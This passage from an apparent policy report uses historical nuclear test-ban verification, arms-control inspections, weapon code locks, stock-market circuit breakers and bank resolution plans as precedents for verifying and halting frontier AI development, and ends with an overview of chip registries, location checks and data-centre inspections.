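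They must then decide whether the source was an explosion. The Geneva experts relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake makes it move down at some of them. That first movement is hard to see in a weak signal. Explosions also produce weaker surface waves, relative to their P-waves, than earthquakes do.

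Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists estimate yield. They first measure the magnitude at each station and average the results:

m = log(A/T) + C

A is the height of the largest P-wave in the first few seconds, in nanometres. T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and C is a correction for distance. They then convert the magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, using a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

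m = a + b log Y

The constants a and b depend on the rock. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the signal than the colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Richards and Zavales give m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the Soviet site.

Ignoring this difference would make Soviet tests look much larger than they were. By the Soviet site's formula, a 150-kiloton explosion there has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to about 470 kilotons, and correcting for half of the difference between the sites would still give about 265. The United States had the same problem in 1965 with its Longshot test in Alaska, which had a yield of 80 kilotons but came out at 300 by the Nevada formula.

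### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were observing it from 1976, although neither had ratified it. The US Air Force soon began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting for the difference in rock, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best correction, the results were consistent with Soviet tests at or below 150 kilotons.

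American officials also misdescribed the random error. They put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been as large as 300. That was possible, but a country could not have relied on it to cheat, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or lower, and the same chance of measuring above 600.

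Seismologists could also have reduced the error by combining different kinds of wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 gives a factor of about 1.6, and combining three gives about 1.5. Combining methods reduces only random error, so any error from using the wrong correction for a site would remain.

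Yields from past Soviet tests would have determined the correction, but the treaty provided for the two countries to exchange such data only on ratification. Several senators did not want to ratify until they were confident that the United States could measure Soviet tests, so the data that might have persuaded them would not arrive until after they had decided.

#### The stations of 1986

A private group made the first progress in this deadlock. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* dates the first station in Kazakhstan to 9 July, six weeks later. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called it the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

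NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The project was cheap by arms-control standards, with NRDC's first-year costs estimated at $2.4 million. The Reagan administration was less welcoming than Moscow. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test site only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred, and they did not accept.

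That August the House voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. NRDC credited its project with influencing the vote, though it had an interest in saying so. The project's more lasting result was evidence that the Soviet Union would let American scientists put instruments near its most secret sites.

#### The experiment of 1988

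The administration's preferred method was CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians use the rate at which it shortens to work out the speed of the shock and the power of the explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet weapons scientists used on-site methods to measure one test in Nevada, on 17 August 1988, and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan that September.

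The Nevada results were embarrassing because CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations reportedly gave 140 kilotons, and the State Department said the test complied. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that year that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurements.

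Even so, after the experiment the two countries negotiated a new verification protocol. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Participants also valued the personal contact, and the leader of the Soviet delegation in Nevada thought meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than the measuring procedures.

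Van der Vink and Paine argue, more cynically, that the dispute about accuracy concealed a dispute within the American government about whether to limit testing at all. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside a bomb whose position the inspectors already know, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for verifying a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote that some of his colleagues liked it for that reason, since work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a complete ban.

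Both accounts can be true. The experiment addressed the objection that officials had raised in public, while improving relations under Mikhail Gorbachev probably did more to weaken their private objections. The experiment is good evidence that rivals can test verification together before ratifying a treaty, but weaker evidence that such tests lead to strong limits, because by 1990 a 150-kiloton ceiling constrained neither side very much.

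### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

Other scientists had been preparing for a complete ban since 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The group designed a worldwide system for sharing seismic data and tried it out three times. Frode Ringdal, who co-wrote *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* with Mykkeltveit and Kværna, was the group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years.

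In the first trial, in 1984, participants mainly exchanged summary measurements, such as arrival times. In 1987 the Group of Scientific Experts agreed to hold a larger trial in which they would also exchange the recorded waveforms, so that analysts in one country could check another's readings. The group lists contributions from experts in 32 countries, including China, India, Iran, Pakistan and both superpowers. The third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal 1996), while diplomats were still negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so they could write the treaty around a system that was already running. But cooperation among experts did not commit their governments. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have never signed the treaty.

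The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, exists only as a preparatory commission for now.

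The commission has nevertheless built most of the International Monitoring System. The full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the position at the end of that year:

| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
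| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

Including 14 laboratories, 307 of the 337 test-ban monitoring facilities are certified. The radionuclide stations matter because escaped radioactive gas can show whether an underground explosion was nuclear or chemical, which seismic waves cannot.

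The system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017. The first was probably smaller than a kiloton and took place while much of the network was unfinished. CTBTO (2026) puts the present detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. This technical record is impressive, but detection did not stop North Korea from testing again. The case is also a limited test of verification, because North Korea announced its tests and had never signed the treaty.

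In a harder case for the system, the United States in February 2026 accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, both far below the threshold. The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places the events more than 100 km from China's Lop Nur test site and quotes the CTBTO's head as saying that this data alone could not establish their cause.

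Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a member could ask for inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test, but this right begins only when the treaty enters into force. Inspectors therefore cannot yet help settle whether a test took place. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October his administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China.

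For now, inspectors can only practise. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The system's provisional status also hurts its upkeep and funding. Some of its equipment is past its intended life, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports a frozen budget and unpaid contributions.

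AI monitoring could run into the same limit. Governments might agree to share power readings or chip records without a treaty, but ambiguous data is of little use if nobody has the right to inspect the site.

### Satellites and missile factories

The United States had satellites that could verify arms limits long before it agreed to any. It first recovered film from a Corona spy satellite in August 1960. Within about a year, the pictures had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25 launchers, far fewer than many had feared. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites from 1962. When the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements in May 1972, they relied on these "national technical means" for verification, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the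 satellites or hide weapons from them.

Twelve years of satellite pictures made SALT easier, although both governments had built the satellites to spy and would have built them even with no prospect of a treaty. The pictures also influenced what the agreements limited. Analysts could count missile silos and submarines in them but not the warheads inside a missile, so the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of launchers. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on the number of AI chips could have the same weakness.

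Verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required closer access. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and inspectors watched both countries destroy 2,692 of them by 1991. For 13 years each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile with a stage that closely resembled one from a banned missile, so the Americans needed to check what left the factory.

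Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had spent years developing seals, sensors and perimeter alarms to protect nuclear sites and support IAEA safeguards, and could adapt them for a factory gate. The preparation was incomplete, however, and an X-ray scanner for missiles leaving Votkinsk did not come into use until 1990. Scher and Thiergart cite Toivanen's 2017 study of the INF Treaty as evidence that effective verification can help bring about agreement.

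Politics probably mattered more than equipment. Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet territory that earlier leaders had refused, and in early 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles depend on limits to American missile defence. Once Soviet inspections became a real prospect, the United States dropped its demand for short-notice inspections almost anywhere, because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its other weapons plants. A government that calls for strict verification may want less of it when its own sites would be inspected too. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

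### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative is the clearest case of technical preparation that led to no agreement. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing a way for the agency to inspect plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons. The two governments had declared large amounts of this material to be surplus, and inspectors were to confirm that none of it went back into bombs.

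Ordinary safeguards would have revealed secrets, because an inspector who measured the exact mass, shape and composition of a plutonium component could learn something about how to design a weapon. The engineers designed an information barrier to prevent this. Detectors examined a sealed container and sent their readings to a computer inside a shielded box. The computer compared the readings with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and a maximum share of the isotope plutonium-240, and showed only a green or red light.

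The host needed proof that the box could not leak classified readings, and the inspector needed proof that nobody had rigged it to show a green light. The inspector might suspect a hidden switch in a box the host built, and the host might suspect a hidden transmitter in one the inspector brought. Harack's scheme for running an agreed program on private AI data and revealing only the result would face much the same problem.

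The engineers demonstrated prototypes, and the lawyers drafted a model agreement. In 2002 the three parties declared the work complete, but neither country signed an inspection agreement. Interest had faded under new presidents in both countries, and no treaty or deadline obliged them to continue. Russia completed a large store for such material at Mayak in 2003, mostly with American money, but IAEA inspectors never used the new methods there.

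The research had some lasting value. Britain and Norway began their own work on information barriers in 2007, and later projects on verifying warhead dismantlement have used the same idea. But the initiative is strong evidence that a working method doesn't necessarily create the will to use it. The joint research discussed in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) could end the same way.

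### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments can also agree on a ban with almost no means of checking it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the SALT agreements, and entered into force in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate and required no declarations. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

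Negotiators accepted this partly because biological work is very hard to verify. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a small building can produce a militarily useful quantity. The United States had also given up its biological weapons in 1969 and thought them of little military value, so it saw less need for proof that others had done the same.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme even though it was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, and the programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States suspected the truth but had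 no right to send investigators. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and a team of American and Russian scientists later showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

Inspections might not have exposed Biopreparat, because its institutes had plausible civilian work to show visitors. When Britain and the United States visited Soviet sites in 1991, they found strong signs of weapons work, but they already had information from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. Routine inspectors without such a source might have learned much less. This suggests that AI verification should include protection for whistleblowers as well as technical instruments.

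Adding verification to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention after it was signed proved very difficult. From 1995 members negotiated a protocol with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the measures would not catch determined violators and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Those objections had some merit, as they would have in 1972, but by 2001 governments already had their ban and had less to gain from accepting inspections.

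### The cases side by side

These cases are few, and most involve the same two superpowers. Writers on arms control are also more likely to remember a method that preceded a famous treaty than one that led to no treaty, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often early preparation succeeds. They do show that states can reach an agreement with almost no verification capacity, as they did with the biological weapons ban, and can fail to reach one even when they have that capacity. Lead times in the table run to signature unless otherwise stated.

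| Case | What existed | Who built it | Lead time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban seismology | Better seismographs and three trials of data exchange | US government from 1959; international experts from 1976 | 37 and 20 years before the 1996 treaty | Signed in 1996, still not in force |
| Joint Verification Experiment | On-site yield measurement | US and Soviet weapons scientists | 14 years after signature, 2 before ratification | Threshold treaty ratified in 1990 |
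| International Monitoring System | 307 certified facilities | CTBTO's preparatory commission | Built after signature, before entry into force | Detected all six North Korean tests; no right to inspect yet |
| Spy satellites | Photographs of missile launchers | US and Soviet governments, for intelligence | 12 years (US), 10 years (Soviet) | SALT limits on launchers, but not warheads |
| INF verification | Seals, sensors and gate monitoring | US laboratories, partly for other purposes | Several years | 2,692 missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
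| Trilateral Initiative | Information barriers and a model agreement | United States, Russia and the IAEA | No agreement came | Methods never put to use |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing | Nobody | None | Secret Soviet violation; verification protocol failed in 2001 |

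## Shutdown devices and plans required in advance in other fields

Most arms-control verification can detect violations but not prevent them, as when a seismograph picks up a forbidden nuclear test. In other fields, governments and regulators have required ways to stop something dangerous to be in place in advance, without waiting for a treaty. Three well-documented cases are the code locks on American nuclear weapons, the trading halts on stock exchanges and the plans that large banks must keep for their own failure.

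### Code locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The idea came from worries about American weapons stationed with NATO allies. The weapons were legally in American custody, but around 1960 visiting members of Congress and scientists saw how weak American control could be in practice. At one German airfield, a nuclear-armed aircraft stood ready for take-off with a German pilot in the cockpit, and the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry told the visitors he would shoot the pilot if he left without permission, and a weapons scientist advised him to shoot the bomb instead.

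President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, American as well as allied, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, each harder than the last:

- to stop a single mentally disturbed person
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
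- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
- to make a captured weapon useless

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably achieve the first aim and would deter troops from unauthorised use. Captured weapons would need a mechanism that destroyed them if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet. He considered the existing equipment good enough for a crash programme and recommended research on better locks alongside it. He expected the widest version of the programme to be complete by August 1964.

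Early electromechanical locks on nuclear weapons took a four-digit code, so a thief who tried one combination every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 within 28 hours. Later locks took six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Engineers also buried the lock inside the weapon and designed it so that tampering would damage parts the weapon needed, forcing its return to the factory. In *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), the Defense Department wrote only that such locks "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. They don't protect against a mistaken order from someone entitled to give it.

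The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use, and they cared more about readiness. The military came to accept the locks partly because it could then disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Wiesner had also pointed out that commanders could return to the old arrangement at any time by giving the code to the American custodian in the field.

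Even so, adoption was slow. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme priority over almost everything else. But in 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members (apparently Greece and Turkey), the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no locks. Installation took another two years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

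US Minuteman missiles had a different coded control, a panel in the underground launch centre. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the code was eight zeros. The military told Congress that it had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 Air Force manual, under which the switches would normally be set to 00000000, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. He also quoted an official history of 1977 that describes removing the code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with a launch order.

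Blair's evidence is strong. Even if the Air Force were right about the digits, a code kept in the launch centre gives little protection against the people who work there. The Air Force finally moved the code so that one of the two crew members could sleep on duty. Real codes also need to be changed regularly, which can take up to 20 hours at a Minuteman site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*.

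Nobody is known to have set off an American nuclear weapon without authority, but that was also true before the weapons had locks, so it is unclear from this record how much the locks helped. They are also an imperfect model for AI. Blocking a weapon by default causes little disruption because it is almost never used, whereas a frontier model is in use all day and would need a steady supply of new permissions. Model weights can also be copied in a way that a bomb cannot.

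### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when share prices fall by a set amount in a day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the first American rules in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in one day in October 1987. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes how the thresholds changed over the next three decades.

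The first triggers for halting trading were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which in 1988 meant about 12% and 19%. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The SEC raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but on 27 October 1997 the market reached both with a fall of about 7%, which the industry thought too small to justify a halt. The SEC then switched to percentage triggers, the lowest at 10%. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, prices fell by 9% and rebounded without reaching any of them.

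Since 2012 the triggers have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3.25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

The trading-halt rule sets in advance whether trading stops, so nobody has to decide at the time. The New York Stock Exchange's chief executive can also suspend all trading in the public interest, but needs the board's approval to do so for more than about two days, according to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend NYSE Rule 1*.

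Major trading firms must take part in at least one test a year and either confirm that they can receive the halt and resume messages or report what went wrong. The exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any real halt. They must also review any fall of more than 5%, which lets them learn from near misses.

The present rules were first triggered in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Trading halted on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March after the market fell by 7%, and each time exchange staff and regulators were on a joint call before the halt began. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly. But across the four halts, about 5,000 options trades went through after the order to stop, and the exchanges had to cancel them. Some futures trading also continued for a minute. All shares were trading again within 30 minutes of the end of each halt.

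The halts clearly stopped trading, but it is less certain that they calmed traders. The New York Stock Exchange thought they had, but the SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came around the start of the day, which left no earlier trading for comparison, and prices usually become steadier after the first hours. DerivSource reported that the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, found that returns stabilised on average after trading resumed, though this doesn't show what would have happened without a halt.

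#### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker might also speed up the fall that sets it off. Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid holding shares they cannot trade, and their sales push the price closer to the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, as prices neared the trigger, they swung much more violently and trading surged, which made a halt more likely. The researchers found support for these predictions in market data. According to MIT Sloan, Chen also questioned whether the United States needed to halt trading so often in March 2020, when the economy really was suffering a major shock.

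Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and suspended it on the night of 7 January, after four trading days. A 5% move in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after the opening. The two triggers were so close together that, once trading resumed after the first, investors had a strong reason to sell immediately. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the process by which trading establishes what shares are worth.

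The American evidence weakly suggests the opposite. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers noted that the index kept falling after the halt on all four days in March 2020, and that on 16 March it fell by 12.18% without reaching the next trigger at 13%. The group concluded that neither trigger had acted as a magnet. This is reasonable evidence about the 13% trigger, but price movements after a halt tell us little about whether fear of the halt had sped up the fall to 7%. Better evidence about the 7% trigger is that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March and then recovered.

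The magnet effect therefore seems to depend on the design and the market. Individual investors dominate China's market, and the Chinese triggers were only two percentage points apart. An SEC advisory group suggested in 2016 raising the first American trigger from 7% to 10% because of the Chinese evidence, but the SEC left it unchanged. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, suggests that a halt would attract prices less if it depended on volatility instead of a fixed level.

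A pause also does not address the cause of a fall in share prices. South Korea stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index falls 8% and again at 15%, and ends trading for the day if the fall reaches 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). It halted trading on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, which was the eighth halt that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

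Halts are easier for stock exchanges than for AI developers. Stock market halts usually last minutes, and every trader in the market has to stop at the same time, so obeying puts no one at a disadvantage. An AI halt might last months, and rivals abroad could use the time to catch up. But the magnet effect could easily occur with AI too. A developer that saw a limit approaching might rush to finish a training run or move copies of its weights abroad.

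### Living wills for banks

Large banks need a shutdown plan as well as a way to shut down, because an abrupt shutdown can do more damage than the losses that caused it. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008 with hardly any preparation, panic spread through the financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the largest banks in the United States to write resolution plans, or living wills, showing how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without a government bailout.

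A resolution plan describes a bank's legal structure, names the services that must continue, estimates how much cash each part would need and explains when the board should file for bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review the plans. If they jointly reject one and the bank does not fix it, they can demand more capital, restrict the bank's growth and eventually order it to sell businesses.

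In August 2014 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve criticised the plans of 11 of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. The plans relied on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and other regulators would behave in a crisis. The FDIC judged all 11 not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that formal finding, so the banks did not yet face a penalty.

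The regulators were tougher in April 2016, when they jointly rejected five plans and gave the banks until 1 October to correct them. Common faults included doubtful estimates of cash needs and triggers too vague to ensure that a board would act in time. Four of the banks made the corrections. Wells Fargo did not, and in December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. The bank satisfied the regulators the following April. The threat of penalties produced better plans. None of these banks has failed since, so nobody knows how well the plans would work.

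The bank failures of 2023 were a harsher test. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was too small to need a Dodd-Frank plan, because Congress had raised the size threshold in 2018, but the bank had filed a plan under a separate FDIC rule in December 2022. Its customers withdrew 42 billion dollars on 9 March 2023 and asked for about 100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank that morning. The FDIC at first promised immediate access only to insured deposits, but most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit. Two days later Signature Bank failed too, and the government decided to protect every depositor at both banks. Officials had to improvise over a weekend even though Silicon Valley Bank had filed its plan only three months earlier.

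Credit Suisse and the Swiss authorities had spent years preparing a resolution plan for the bank's possible failure. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government instead used emergency legislation to arrange the bank's sale to UBS. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, later found that the authorities could have carried out the plan. They had judged a sale less dangerous for the financial system. The sale may have been the right choice, but it shows that officials may not use a workable plan if they fear the consequences.

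When a bank fails, another bank can take over its accounts and serve its customers the next business day. But if regulators halt an AI model because it is dangerous, they will not want a competitor to run it. Banks' living wills are still a useful template for listing in advance which hospitals, utilities and other customers depend on a service and how they would manage without it.

### Designing a halt that works

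The history of the American thresholds shows the risk of writing a fixed number into a rule for halting AI. Rising share prices turned a 12% trigger into a 4.5% trigger in eight years. A fixed limit on training compute would instead become too loose as algorithms improve. Percentages solved the problem for exchanges because everyone could see the same index, and the company behind the S&P 500 calculates it independently at three data centres. AI has no comparable measure that everyone trusts, and Kaplan's objection to pretraining loss shows how hard it would be to choose one.

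Rehearsals need to be realistic as well as regular. The stray options trades of March 2020 went through even though exchanges had run industry-wide tests for years. In June 2024 American regulators were still finding weaknesses in four of the biggest banks' plans for unwinding derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). Some appeared only when examiners changed the conditions a bank had chosen. An AI developer's halt capability would deserve more confidence if an outsider chose when to test it, watched staff stop a real training run and measured the halt latency.

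Who or what should order a halt depends on how quickly the danger grows. Automatic rules suit share prices, which can collapse in minutes, but they need an uncontroversial trigger. Where people have to use judgement, the law should specify who decides and how long their decision lasts. The limit of about two days on halts ordered by the New York Stock Exchange's chief executive is a good precedent, because a halt that lapses unless a board or court renews it is harder to abuse, and officials might be less reluctant to order one. Another lesson, from the Minuteman case, is that the people who operate a system should not also hold the only key to it.

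Exchanges plan how to restart trading as carefully as how to halt it. Futures on the S&P 500 begin trading again five minutes before a 15-minute halt ends, so that investors have some idea of prices before shares reopen. An AI developer could likewise restore a model to a few closely watched users first. That restart would be harder to schedule because it would depend on a judgment that the model was safe enough to resume, rather than on a fixed waiting time.

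A halt mechanism can also do harm. Wiesner acknowledged that a locked weapon would be useless if the code failed to arrive. An attacker who gained control of an AI cut-off mechanism could shut down services that millions of people use. Extra approvals would make such an attack harder, but they would also slow the halt. Exchanges can accept an occasional unnecessary halt because it lasts only 15 minutes. A false alarm that stopped a major AI service for a week would do much more damage, so the designers of an AI halt mechanism would have reason to prefer narrower first steps, such as pausing one training run or one group of users.

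## Monitoring of AI development that can be built now

A government that orders its companies to stop training AI needs evidence that they have stopped, and a rival government that stops in return needs the same evidence about those companies. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about the computations that data centres perform. They thought a few years of intense work would probably make this possible.

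They reached that conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of compute could achieve. They also supposed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. Some agreements would still be easy to verify. States that pool chips or money in a joint project could verify it today, because such institutions normally give their members enough information. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would be the hardest to verify, and the researchers expected only limited verification of them after five years of serious effort.

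Scher and Thiergart had sounded more hopeful a year earlier, when they thought states could probably verify many AI agreements even if the need arose very soon. Most of the difference comes from inspectors' access. They assumed strong political will and pointed out that inspectors inside a building can often replace technology that does not exist yet. The two studies are not fully independent, since Scher also contributed to the Oxford one.

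The main mechanisms vary a good deal in what they reveal and in how soon they could work:

| Mechanism | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip, and where | What the chip is doing; chips that never entered the registry | Can start now, with inspections |
| On-chip location check | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing | Needs more secure chips or an added processor |
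| Declaration and inspection | The equipment at a declared site | Undeclared sites; the computation itself | Immediate, given access |
| Traffic records | How much data moves between groups of chips | What the data means | Limits on traffic need minor changes to existing technology; recorders a state could not defeat need research |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work matches what the chips did | Work on chips outside the scheme | A few years |
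| Checks built into chips | Memory contents and connections of each chip | Chips without the device | Up to two years to design and test one version, then fitting |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, practices and figures | Anything the company withholds | First trials in 2026 |

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry has an entry for every AI chip. Officials create the entry at the factory, or when an inspector first counts a chip already in use, and update it when the chip is sold, moved or scrapped. The registry needs a definition of an AI chip, and Scher and Thiergart note that American export controls already supply one. It also needs protection against smuggling. Export controls make a registry easier to run because fewer governments have to take part when fewer countries hold large numbers of chips.

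Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the tasks that must start early. If a registry began in 2030, many chips would already have gone untracked since leaving the factory, and officials would have to trust the owners' declarations about most of them. The IAEA faces the same problem when a country with an old nuclear industry first accepts safeguards.

Inspectors can confirm locations by visiting, but a chip could also report its own. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds can be no further away by cable than

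d = 200 × t / 2 km

The division by two accounts for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 km from the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. Network congestion makes a chip seem further away than it is, so the method is good at confirming that a chip is in the right region but poor at finding its exact address. Owners who would rather not publish the address may welcome that imprecision.

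The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who obtains it can forge the chip's signature. They therefore expect location checks to require better protection against tampering, either in newly made chips or in a second processor installed beside existing ones. Even a chip in its registered location may be training a forbidden model.

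### Declarations and inspections

Under a declaration system, the owner of a data centre lists its chips, how they connect and what they are for. Inspectors then check the list and install cameras, mainly to show that no chips are removed. This needs no new technology, but inspectors need permission to enter, which governments may refuse for reasons unrelated to AI. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors do not see sensitive things unrelated to their work.

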